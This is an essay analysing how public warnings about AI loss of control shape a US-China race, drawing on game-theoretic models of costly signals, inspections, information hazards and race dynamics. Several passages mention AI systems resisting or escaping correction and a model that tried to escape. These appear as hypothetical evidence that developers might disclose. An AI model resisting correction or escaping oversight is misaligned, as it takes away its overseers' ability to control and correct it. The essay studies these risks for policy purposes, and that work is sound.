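A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. In Jervis's example, Britain after the Napoleonic Wars could be relaxed about trouble on the continent because it could wait for an aggressor to reveal itself and still stop it. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and couldn't wait. A government that expects to catch up after a rival's head start in AI is in Britain's position, while one that expects the first superintelligence to decide the outcome within weeks is in Austria's position or a worse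 one.

The dilemma is also milder when defending is easier than attacking and when governments can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. It isn't clear whether advanced AI would favour attack or defence, but it makes the two kinds of preparation hard to tell apart. Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as chatbots, make it easy to turn civilian AI to military use. That makes it hard to infer why another state is developing them.

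Jervis also cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built a railway, if Russia built one, and if both did. It recommended building, but left out the possibility that neither would. A government can overlook mutual restraint simply because nobody has suggested it, and publicity can at least bring the option to its attention.

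### Knowing that the other side knows

Even if both governments are frightened, they may go on racing because neither knows enough about what the other believes.

Suppose two equal rivals, the United States and China, both put C at 5 but keep this secret. Each thinks the other is only 10% likely to be afraid. A government with this level of fear will pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 20% likely to pause, so both race.

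Now suppose an American spy learns that the Chinese leadership is terrified of losing control of AI. Washington still won't pause, because it knows that Beijing thinks the Americans are unafraid and will therefore keep racing. Suppose a Chinese spy then discovers that the Americans are terrified too. Each government now knows about the other's fear, but neither knows that the other has discovered its own. Each still expects the other to race, so both do.

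Both governments need what game theorists call common knowledge. Each must know that both fear the danger, know that the other knows this, and so on. Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries will keep having reasons to accelerate until they can coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks.

There is good reason to issue warnings publicly, because if a scientist briefs each government in secret, neither learns what the other has heard. If the scientist testifies on television instead, both governments hear the warning and each knows that the other could have heard it too. But this makes only the warning common knowledge, not whether either government believes it. Washington can be certain that Chinese officials have read an open letter and still not know whether they believed it. A joint statement by the two leaders would reveal more, particularly if they named the danger and said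 what they would do about it.

Common knowledge of the danger still doesn't guarantee a pause, because two rational and frightened governments will both race if each expects the other to. To pause, they also need to agree on when to stop, what counts as stopping, and what happens if one of them starts again. Katzke and Futerman suggest that it would be enough for each government to show that it was reliably rational, but I think this is too optimistic.

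Each government's expectations of the other can also get worse. Jervis points out that a hunter in a stag hunt who voices his suspicions makes the others more afraid that he will leave, so they have more reason to leave first. When the Trump administration argued in September 2026 that China wouldn't pause, it gave Beijing a reason to expect that the United States wouldn't either.

### Why a rival's warning is hard to believe

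A state's warning about AI is weak evidence of danger if the state risks nothing by giving it and gains if its rival believes it. Suppose the leading state, which wins 88% of the time, privately thinks AI is perfectly safe. If it can scare its rival into pausing while it races on, its chance of winning rises to 97%. The state behind would gain even more by scaring the leader, since its chance would rise from 12% to 38%. Each state therefore has a motive to exaggerate the danger and a reason to distrust the other's warnings. Beijing could easily take American warnings as this kind of exaggeration.

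Warnings about AI may be no more credible to China when they come from companies instead of the US government. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, DeepMind's superhuman Go-playing system. They treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Someone who sees a company's achievements that way will probably see its warnings that way too.

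However, listeners need to trust the speaker only about things they can't check. If American researchers publish an experiment in which an AI system resists correction, Chinese researchers can try the same experiment on their own systems. If they get the same result, it hardly matters why the Americans published it. This is a strong reason to publish evidence along with a warning, because evidence can spread belief in the danger even between governments that don't trust each other.

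A promise to hold back is harder to check, because it concerns what a government will do later. Suppose B would pause if it were sure that A was afraid. If A is afraid, with C at 5, it gains about 0.8 when both sides pause instead of racing, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. If A isn't afraid, with C at 1, it gains about 0.3 if it tricks B into pausing and then races itself. A gains by saying it is afraid in either case, so B learns nothing from hearing it. But if A had to give up something worth 0.5 to convince B, it would do so only if it were afraid.

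This is the basic idea of a costly signal, which the political scientist Andrew Kydd used to explain how distrustful states can build trust. He defined trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. If trustworthy states will risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones, they can show that they are trustworthy by taking a step that is too risky for an untrustworthy state but not for them. Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments (*Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, 2020) and found that signals changed people's behaviour in the direction he predicted, though the participants had far less at stake than a state whose survival is at risk.

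### What makes a signal believable

Yoder (2026) stresses in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a signal has to penalize a dishonest sender but needn't penalize an honest one. For example, if a government will lose an election for breaking its promise to pause, it faces no penalty as long as it keeps its word.

Yoder thinks reassuring a rival is harder than threatening one, for three reasons. A rising state has to behave well while it is weak, whatever it plans to do once it is strong. Most reassuring steps, such as reducing one's forces, are risky even for a peaceful state. And when a state does take a reassuring step, its rival often can't tell why.

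China's rise illustrates the first problem. In the early 2000s China mostly cooperated with institutions led by the United States. Some American observers pointed out that a hostile China would have done the same, since cooperation let it grow without provoking opposition. The United States was never reassured and hedged against China.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the idea to AI. It distinguishes the same four kinds of costly signal as Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020). The examples in the table are CSET's. Most of the problems are ones that Patell and Guest raise about a harder case, in which the United States tries to prove that it wouldn't use overwhelming AI to destroy other states' independence.

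| Kind of signal | When the state pays | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models | Voters may not mind if their leader breaks a promise to a rival |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | Large investments in testing facilities | A bluffer can pay too |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continuing checks on AI systems and chips | A bluffer can pay until it is far enough ahead |
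| Reducible costs | At once, but it can earn some of the cost back | Investment in models that people can understand better | The cost may be too small compared with the prize |

Quek tested all four in experiments. Each made a promise or threat more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when the cost was low. Patell and Guest suggest that states put assets in escrow, which a state would get back if it kept its word and lose if it didn't. They admit that the assets might have to be enormous, and that great wealth today could look trivial to a country that AI had made much richer.

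They are especially doubtful about sunk costs, because an aggressive state has more to gain than a restrained one if its rivals leave it alone. In the example above, only a frightened A would give up something worth 0.5, because A is trying to prove fear of losing control rather than restraint. That fear gives a state a strong reason of its own to want a mutual pause, and a state without it gains less from pretending. But the example measures everything against the value of winning. An unafraid government that cared three times as much about winning as a frightened one would make the same sacrifice in order to deceive. So a sunk cost can show that a government is afraid, provided that its rival doesn't suspect it of extraordinary ambition.

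Public warnings could help leaders tie their hands, which means making promises that voters would punish them for breaking. Yoder argues that voters tend to be hawkish, and cites experiments in which they punished leaders less for breaking reassuring promises than for backing down from threats, or didn't punish them at all. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment with a more hopeful result. Neither side considers voters who think racing could kill them. Such voters would have a selfish reason to punish a leader who resumed racing, and a rival government could see this in opinion polls. That would make an American promise not to race more believable, but it would do less for a Chinese one, because China's leaders don't face competitive elections.

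But fear is a limited basis for trust, because a government that holds back because it can't control AI loses that reason once it thinks it can. Leaders also can't bind their successors, as Jervis notes, and Patell and Guest add that a country's aims may change as overwhelming power comes within reach. So even if a state proves it is afraid, other states learn little about how it would behave after solving the control problem.

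The United States could separately try to reassure its rival that it wouldn't abuse a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest propose writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI system should behave. They don't think this would guarantee anything, since nobody can yet make AI systems refuse reliably. But a rival that isn't sure whether a decisive advantage is possible, or whether the United States would abuse one, may need only a little more confidence. In Jervis's terms, such measures reduce how much a state would lose by being exploited, which makes it easier for a frightened state to risk pausing.

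### Slowing down first

A government can show most directly that it takes a warning seriously by slowing its own projects, because a government that wasn't afraid would be giving up something it wants. A complete pause would reduce a state's chance of winning an equal race to 18%, but it could start with something smaller, such as delaying its next large training run by six months. It could also say that it would extend the delay only if its rival did the same, which would limit its losses if the rival kept going.

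The leading state is in the best position to pause first. In the earlier example, it still wins 62% of the time if it pauses and its rival races. This fits Jervis's view that a state with a margin of safety can take more risks to cooperate.

The rival would still have to believe that fear was the reason for a delay. A country might also delay a training run because it is short of chips or electricity, or because residents don't want a data centre next to them. If it announces the delay in advance, explains it and keeps to it when chips become available, these explanations become less plausible.

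### Opening projects to inspection

Katzke and Futerman distinguish inspections from commitments, which address mistrust by changing what a state gains or loses. They doubt that any realistic commitment could do this when a state thinks its survival is at stake. Inspections leave the gains and losses as they are but let each side see whether the other is keeping its word. Since each side wants to hold back if the other does, that may be enough to keep both from racing.

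The more both governments fear losing control of AI, the less certain each needs to be that the other is holding back before it does the same, so inspections can be less conclusive. Warnings about losing control can therefore partly substitute for inspections, and vice versa.

Inspectors would have to check that the AI systems they know about are within the agreed limits and that there are no others. Patell and Guest think both are difficult. A country may refuse to show its systems because inspectors could learn how to build better ones. Anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, so inspectors would learn little about the version in use a month later. To rule out a secret project, inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power across the country.

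This conflict between openness and security is an old problem in arms control. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that it makes arms control agreements rare. A state has to reveal enough to prove it is complying, but not so much that it becomes vulnerable. This is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and the country uses it widely.

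AI in general is such a technology, but Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be different. It would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and no economy would depend on superintelligence before it existed. I find the point about data centres more convincing than the claim that the project would be separate from ordinary AI. The companies trying to build superintelligence also sell AI to the public, and satellite images don't show what a data centre is computing. Katzke and Futerman also warn that inspections would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. CSET's idea of accounting for the chips inside data centres would help, but it would require far more cooperation than satellite images do.

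### Sharing alignment methods

States could also publish their methods for keeping AI under control, including alignment code, training procedures and safety tests, while keeping the rest of their AI work secret, as proposed in the online essay *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*. If the United States finds a better way to detect deception by an AI system and classifies it, a Chinese project remains as dangerous as before, and a Chinese accident could harm Americans too. Publishing it would make both countries' projects safer. According to the essay, the United States would give up almost nothing, because alignment methods don't help anyone train bigger models.

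Some safety methods would also help a rival build more capable AI, as the essay accepts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that people prefer, made AI systems both better behaved and more useful. But the essay argues that tests, monitoring systems and tools for understanding what happens inside a model add little capability. When a method improves both safety and capability, a state could leave out the details that would help a rival most, though it would sometimes have to accept a small loss.

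This answer is reasonable for tests and monitoring. It is weaker for methods that make AI systems reliably do what people want, because reliability is much of what makes a system useful to a company or an army. A rival might also need such a method before it dared to use its most powerful system. And safer racing can make a pause less attractive (risk compensation). If sharing reduced the risk from 15% to 10% without slowing anyone down, the joint-pause threshold for equal rivals would rise from 1.6 to 2.9. Two governments with C at 2 could have kept to a pause before, but each would then be tempted to race.

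Sharing is therefore most valuable when the states are going to race anyway. It is also weaker evidence than it seems that a government intends to slow down. A government with no such intention can also publish a method if it gives up nothing by doing so, as the essay argues is true of pure alignment work. Publishing a method that would also make the rival's AI more capable is a real sacrifice and so stronger evidence of the government's intentions, but it also helps the rival more.

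The essay also proposes requiring developers to disclose alignment failures, which may build more trust than sharing the methods that work. A state that reveals how its own systems escaped correction embarrasses itself and its companies, and gives its rival little help in building a stronger system. If the disclosure includes enough detail to repeat the test, the rival can check whether its own systems fail in the same way.

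## What else a warning reveals: the prize and who is ahead

A developer that discloses how its AI system escaped correction also reveals that it has built a system capable of doing so. A rival government could conclude that AI is more powerful than it had realized, or that the developer's country is further ahead than it had thought. Either conclusion gives that government a reason to hurry, even if it fully believes the warning.

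### How a warning can advertise the prize

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) catalogues ways that true information can cause harm. Information can be dangerous because of its details, like the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or because it contains a useful general idea, like using nuclear fission to build a bomb. A warning can do harm without revealing either if it draws someone's attention to a capability they had overlooked. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard, and it can arise even if the facts have been public for years.

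Bostrom reasons that anyone who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from and doesn't know which would work best. If defenders talk mostly about viral weapons, an adversary can infer that viruses are more promising than chemicals or explosives. The better defenders identify their own greatest weaknesses, the more their conclusions help an attacker.

A government that races to build AI usually wants power rather than destruction, but it has a similar search problem. It could spend its money on submarines, missiles, quantum computers or AI, and it can't judge all of them equally well. When famous scientists say that AI could overpower every army on earth, they narrow the search considerably. Even if they add that nobody could control such AI, they are still telling the government that it would be powerful.

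*Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (2023), by Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk on the blog Cold Takes, describes how this can happen in an ordinary conversation. You want to convince a friend that building AI carelessly is dangerous. Your friend won't care unless AI is going to be powerful, so you begin with that. That point is easier to understand, so your friend accepts it, misses the rest, and sets out to make sure the right country builds AI first. Karnofsky has seen something like this happen several times, and worries about it most with national security officials. He gives no examples, so it is hard to tell how common it is. He also disagrees with people who think raising awareness has done more harm than good so far.

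Keeping quiet has its own risks. Bostrom points out that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable. He doesn't try to measure how common or serious attention hazards are, and he is inclined to believe that studying existential risks reduces those risks on balance. So his paper gives a reason warnings might backfire, but no evidence that they usually do.

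### A worked example

Some made-up numbers can show when a warning would bring a state into a race. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is transformative, meaning it would change the balance of power between states. Experts would have an 80% chance of issuing a warning if AI is transformative, and a 10% chance of issuing one by mistake if it isn't.

Out of 100 such situations, AI is transformative in 20, and the experts warn in 16 of those. They also warn in 8 of the other 80. So 16 of the 24 warnings are about AI that is transformative, and a government that hears a warning should raise its estimate of the chance that AI is transformative from 20% to 67%.

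Suppose an AI programme costs 3. If AI is transformative, racing brings an expected gain of 7 but also adds a 10% chance of a harm, D. If AI isn't transformative, the government has wasted its 3. The table shows what the government can expect from racing, compared with staying out.

| Size of the harm, D | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.8 | 1 |
| 25 | −2.1 | 0 |
| 40 | −2.4 | −1 |

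If D is 10, the warning turns a net loss of 1.8 into a gain of 1, so the state enters the race. If D is above 25, it stays out. The government makes no mistake in either case, since it believes the experts and takes the danger fully into account. It enters when D is 10 because the prize now looks likely enough to make racing worthwhile.

In general, let p be the probability that AI is transformative, G the gain from racing, h the added chance of harm and k the cost of a programme. A state should enter if

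p × (G − h × D) > k

A warning can raise p, which encourages racing, and it can raise h or D, which discourages it. The state enters if p rises enough to lift the left side above k despite any increase in expected harm. In the example, the government already knew about the 10% risk. If it had previously assumed that AI was perfectly safe, racing would have looked like a loss of 1.6 instead of 1.8, and the government would still enter after the warning if D were 10.

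The size of D therefore matters a great deal. Because D covers only what the state itself would lose, it depends on who the government thinks will suffer. Officials who hear that AI is "dangerous to the world" may picture a disaster that mostly hits other countries, or a weapon they could point at someone else. Karnofsky recommends emphasizing that AI could turn on the people who build it, because this directly suggests that rushing to build it is a bad idea. He also wants people to explain how AI could develop dangerous goals, so that the concern doesn't sound like science fiction. In the example, an explanation like this would raise D without changing p much.

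The effect on p also depends on how much the government trusts the experts. If it thinks they would issue a warning with probability 0.6 even when AI isn't transformative, perhaps to attract funding, then a warning raises its estimate only from 20% to 25%. With D at 10, it still expects to lose 1.5 by racing. A warning is less likely to draw a cynical government into the race, though presumably also less likely to frighten it.

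If the government knew that the experts were free to speak, their silence would also change its estimate. With the original numbers, silence should lower the estimate from 20% to about 5%. Experts who stay silent about a real danger could therefore keep a government out of the race, but only while it trusts that they would have spoken up.

### Governments that already want AI

The main objection to this argument is that the leading governments have little left to learn about the prize. President Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, 2023). The White House called its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" (Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026).

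Suppose a government is already 95% sure that AI is transformative but has never considered that it might be dangerous. Before the warning, it expects a gain of 3.65 from racing. The warning raises its estimate to about 99%, which barely changes the expected gain, but also introduces the 10% chance of harm. If D is 10, the expected gain falls to about 3. If D is above 40, the government should drop out of the race. The warning therefore makes this government less inclined to race, although it would draw an undecided government in.

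This suggests that attention hazard is now a smaller problem for the United States and China than for countries that haven't decided how much to invest in advanced AI. It was probably a bigger problem ten or fifteen years ago, when few officials had thought about superintelligence.

However, a government can be certain that AI is valuable and still underestimate how valuable. Many officials expect AI to make companies more productive and armies more effective. Someone who warns about superintelligence is describing a much more powerful technology that could decide every other contest between states. If the government in the example becomes certain that AI is transformative, and the warning also doubles the expected gain from 7 to 14, the new 10% risk outweighs the larger prize only if D is above 70.

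Futurism reported that Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in an essay about the risks of AI that it is "such a glittering prize" that civilization finds it very difficult to restrain. Amodei was explaining why people race, but a government minister who had doubted the value of AI could read this as a reason to join the race.

### Would it be safer not to know who is ahead?

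Warnings often come with evidence of capability, such as test results or reports of incidents. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started a project to help defenders repair the software. Readers learned about a danger, but they also learned that Anthropic had a model that could find those vulnerabilities.

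In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman studied what happens when competitors learn about each other's capabilities. In their model, several teams race to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ (mu) and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

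A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If another team succeeds, the first team's payoff is 1 minus its enmity towards the winner. A team with enmity 0 doesn't mind who wins, while for a team with enmity 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is higher, the teams' capabilities tend to differ more, so cutting safety is less likely to change who wins.

Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1, and both know that one of them leads by 0.3. The team behind gets nothing if it loses, so it takes no precautions. The leader can then raise its safety level only to 0.3, because with any more it would lose. At that level it wins, but has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. If it led by 1 or more, it could be completely safe and still win.

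If each team knows only its own capability, it bases its safety level on that. With enmity at 1, safety is half of capability, up to a maximum of 1. A strong team can be careful because it will probably win anyway. A weak team takes more risks, but it wins only if its rival is even weaker. The worst outcomes therefore require both teams to be weak, whereas if capabilities are public, they require only that the teams be close in capability.

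In the remaining case, the teams don't even know their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. The table applies their formulas to two teams.

| Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
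| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The percentages are the chances of disaster. Ignorance is always safest here, and when μ is 2, making capabilities public adds to the danger. Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information". But in their model, when enmity is 0.5 and μ is 1, the race is safer if both teams know everything than if each knows only its own capability. They suggest that teams share more information when enmity and μ are low, and keep more of it secret when either is high. They add that secrecy could make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

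### Decisiveness

In that model, even the smallest lead guarantees a win. Real research involves a lot of luck, and a weaker team may find the right idea first. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore added decisiveness, m, which measures how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. Performance is capability minus safety, as before. The formula for a state's chance of winning is the one in Roussel and colleagues' model, with m in place of 1/σ, so high decisiveness means low technological uncertainty. If A leads by 0.1, it wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 73% when m is 10, and over 99% when m is 50. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the case in which m is infinite.

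Higher decisiveness generally makes a race more dangerous. A state has little reason to give up some safety if doing so barely improves its chance of winning, but if the smallest improvement settles the race, both states will be tempted to give up a lot.

Decisiveness also affects whether states are safer knowing each other's capabilities. If they learn that they are far apart, the leader can be careful because it is likely to win anyway, and the state behind can see that cutting corners probably won't help. If they learn that they are close, both will cut corners to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the harm from close races outweighs the benefit from uneven ones only when decisiveness is high. In their main example, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is above about 6, and safer below that.

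This happens because, when both states know they are almost level, a little more randomness makes corner-cutting much less useful, so both quickly become more careful. A state that doesn't know its rival's capability can't tell whether it is in a close race, so its behaviour changes more slowly.

Even when decisiveness is high, public knowledge may add little risk. With the same numbers, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 49% chance of disaster whether or not the states know each other's capabilities. The curse is clearer when μ is larger, as in the second row of the table.

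Roussel and colleagues usually set σ to 0.1, which corresponds to an m of 10. A σ of 0.2 corresponds to an m of 5, which is on the other side of the crossover, so a modest disagreement about how predictable AI research is could reverse the advice about whether to publish capabilities.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers still have to search for an approach that works, and high when they are improving an existing technology. Decisiveness can also rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what they had to do, and the United States began to spend heavily and take more risks.

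If superintelligence comes mainly from training larger versions of today's models, the race is probably quite decisive, and publishing evidence that two countries are level would be risky. If it requires an idea that nobody has had yet, the same evidence should do less harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that unjustified hype about rapid and certain progress can make a race more dangerous.

### Far apart isn't always safe

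Emery-Xu and colleagues use Soviet missiles to illustrate the effect of a large gap. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the Americans would give up. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build more missiles. By 1961, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented this race by credibly showing what it had.

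This might not have worked. If the Soviet Union had shown that it was far ahead, the Americans might have given up, as the model predicts, or panicked. Showing that it was far behind would probably have been more reassuring. The example supports the claim that unverified boasts are dangerous more strongly than the claim that frightened states give up when they are losing.

How a state reacts to being behind seems to depend on how much it fears its rival. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that if the rivals are only moderately adversarial, or the trailing state isn't very capable, it won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But when enmity is high, a larger gap makes the race more dangerous, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the results. A Chinese government that thought it could live with an American victory might respond to evidence of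 a large American lead by being careful, but one that expected the United States to use superintelligence to overthrow it might take enormous risks.

### Knowing the danger is different from knowing the score

Neither Armstrong and colleagues nor Emery-Xu and colleagues show that warnings backfire. Both vary what competitors know about capability, but they keep the danger the same and assume each team knows exactly how much risk it takes when it gives up some safety. A warning about loss of control would be news to a government because the government doesn't know how large that risk is.

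To compare democracies with autocracies, Emery-Xu and colleagues vary how bad a disaster would be for the states, assuming that democracies care more about avoiding casualties. They find that as a disaster becomes worse for the states on average, the race becomes safer or stays the same, whatever the states know about each other's capabilities. This suggests that a warning should make both governments more careful if it makes them think a disaster would be worse.

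Both models also assume that everyone is already racing, so they can't represent a government that joins because a warning convinced it that AI was valuable, or one that quits out of fear. The toy example above has the opposite limitation, since it covers the decision to enter but not how carefully a state behaves afterwards.

### When one announcement reveals both

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models warnings directly, but between AI laboratories rather than states. A laboratory that finds evidence of a hazard can publish it or stay silent. The evidence proves that the hazard is real but doesn't directly reveal the laboratory's progress. A rival can still guess at that progress, because advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often.

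In Ding's numerical example, a laboratory finds a hazard 20% of the time. The chance that it has also reached an important research milestone is 70% if it finds a hazard and 10% if it doesn't. If its rival speeds up its own research, the rival's payoff falls by 3, and by another 3 for the added risk if the hazard is real. Speeding up also adds 10 to the rival's payoff, but only if the laboratory has reached the milestone.

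Before hearing anything, the rival would lose 1.4 on average by speeding up. If it could learn that the hazard was real without learning anything about the laboratory's progress, it would expect to lose 3.8. But a real hazard also means a 70% chance that the laboratory has reached the milestone. Taking both into account, the rival expects to gain 1 by speeding up, so it hurries even though it completely believes the warning.

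Laboratories can anticipate this, and those that have reached the milestone lose more when a rival speeds up, so they are more likely to keep a hazard secret. A voluntary warning is therefore weaker evidence of progress than a hazard found in a compulsory inspection. In the example, the probability that the laboratory has reached the milestone falls from 70% to 60%. At 60%, the rival gains nothing on average by speeding up, and it does so after only some warnings.

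Warnings can still make everyone safer, because they help other people defend themselves. In Ding's example, defenders who act on a warning reduce the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, while a rival that speeds up increases it by 4. With a moderate reward for publishing, the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings, so each warning reduces the chance of an accident by about 0.6 points on average. With a larger reward, more laboratories publish, but the rival always speeds up, so each warning increases the chance of an accident by 1 point.

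Ding proves that voluntary warnings reduce the risk if laboratories get no reward at all. A laboratory whose only motive is to avoid an accident that would hurt it too will publish only if the benefit from better defences outweighs the harm from its rival's reaction. Publicity and subsidies weaken this guarantee because they give a laboratory other reasons to publish. Sam Altman, head of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, dismissed the presentation of Mythos Preview as "fear-based marketing". If he was right, Anthropic's decision to publish is weaker evidence that publishing was safe.

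It is hard to say how often competitors react this way. Soon after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI expanded a programme that gave selected users access to its cybersecurity tools, but the programme had existed since February. Ding acknowledges that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. In a clearer case, OpenAI reported that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow, within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough. This shows a laboratory can respond quickly to news of a rival's progress, but the news had nothing to do with danger.

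Defenders can fix software once they know about a vulnerability, but nobody knows how to make the world able to withstand an uncontrolled superintelligence. A warning about loss of control therefore has to reduce risk mainly by making people more careful. If people don't become more careful, little may offset the harm from a rival state that speeds up.

The people giving the warning may also have no AI project of their own. When MIRI says that superintelligence would kill everyone, Chinese officials learn nothing about how far American companies have got, because MIRI would say this whoever was ahead. They learn a good deal about it when an American company says that its newest model tried to escape. Campaigners' warnings can draw attention to the prize, but information about who is ahead comes mostly from developers and governments.

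### Secrecy can make a pause harder

Ding suggests separating the danger from the news about progress by also letting laboratories report hazards confidentially to defenders. The laboratories with the most to lose then no longer have to choose between telling everyone and telling nobody. In the example with a moderate reward, adding a confidential channel reduces the chance that a rival speeds up after a public warning from 61% to 8%, and makes the total reduction in accident risk more than six times as large.

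This works when the aim is to repair something without alerting a rival. It works less well when the aim is a joint pause, because each side then needs to see what the other is doing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can develop AI at any speed up to a maximum, while safety research advances more slowly. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The firms can avoid this risk by advancing only as fast as safety research does, which the paper calls pacing.

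If each firm keeps its newest models secret for a while before releasing them, a firm that cheats can race until its rival notices, and by then it has a lasting lead. Cheating is more tempting when the secrecy lasts longer.

To illustrate how this depends on the danger, suppose safety research advances half as fast as AI can. A year of development at full speed raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 30% and reduces its rival's at a rate of 20%, and both firms discount future profits by 15% a year. When AI is ahead of safety research, the risk of disaster is the same regardless of the size of the gap.

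| Yearly risk of disaster | Longest period of secrecy at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 6% | 1 year |
| 10% | Nearly 6 years |
| 15% or more | Any |

With a 6% risk, the firms can keep to a safe pace only if each learns within a year what the other has built. With a 10% risk, they can tolerate much more secrecy, because racing is less attractive even to a firm that goes undetected for a while. Here too, a believable warning can partly substitute for inspections, though in all of these cases the firms could still race because each expects the other to.

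Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If they do, and the two governments have no prospect of a pause, learning that their capabilities are level mostly gives them a reason to cut corners. But once they are trying to keep to a pause, the same information lets each see that the other isn't cheating. Developers therefore have a reason to be careful about publishing impressive test results alongside a general warning, and governments have a reason to demand those results from each other as soon as they start negotiating.

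## How the danger becomes a reason to get ahead or to attack

A government can fully believe a warning and want to reduce the danger, yet still decide to race if it thinks it would handle superintelligence more carefully than its rival would. It then sees the warning as a reason to get ahead.

### The argument for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series from June 2024. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes its central claim, that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that the United States could, if necessary, give up part of its lead to put extra work into alignment just as AI began to improve itself rapidly, and could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

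Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the assumptions behind the wider case for racing before they attack it. Together with Aschenbrenner's claim, these give the following argument:

1. Somebody will probably build superintelligence soon.
2. Whoever controls it first could dominate every other state.
3. Controlling it is hard, but researchers could learn how if they had enough time.
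4. They have to do much of this work late, because results from weak systems may not hold for strong ones and because they will need powerful AI to help them.
5. A state in a close race can't afford to stop at that point, but a state that is a year ahead can.
6. The careful state would spend the time on safety, and its rival might not.

It follows that the careful state should build up as long a lead as it can.

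The argument depends on the fourth premise, that researchers can't solve alignment in advance. If they could, a state could do that work first and wouldn't need a lead at the end. Some AI companies have made plans based on the same premise. OpenAI once intended to build an AI system that could do alignment research as well as a person, then use it to align stronger systems.

A frightening warning strengthens the argument as long as it doesn't undermine the third premise. A government that expects alignment to take three extra months needs only a small lead. If experts convince it that the work will take two years, it has to race much harder to get a bigger one.

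### How much safety a lead could buy

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing companies, but its equations can also show what a state might gain from a lead. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are only illustrative. In the model, each month of safety research makes all later systems about 8% less dangerous.

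The table shows the chance of catastrophe, calculated from Gan's equations, if a state uses its lead to pause building stronger AI, adds no new chips and continues its safety research. "Halfway" means halfway to the final level of capability, which the state reaches after about 15 months.

| Length of the pause | State stops at the start | State stops halfway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 3 months | 66% | 72% |
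| 6 months | 57% | 70% |
| 1 year | 40% | 67% |
| 2 years | 18% | 64% |

A year's pause reduces the risk a lot at the start but only a little halfway through, because by then the state has dangerous systems and keeps running them while it studies them. If it could switch them off and still learn as quickly, a year's pause at that point would lower the risk to 51%.

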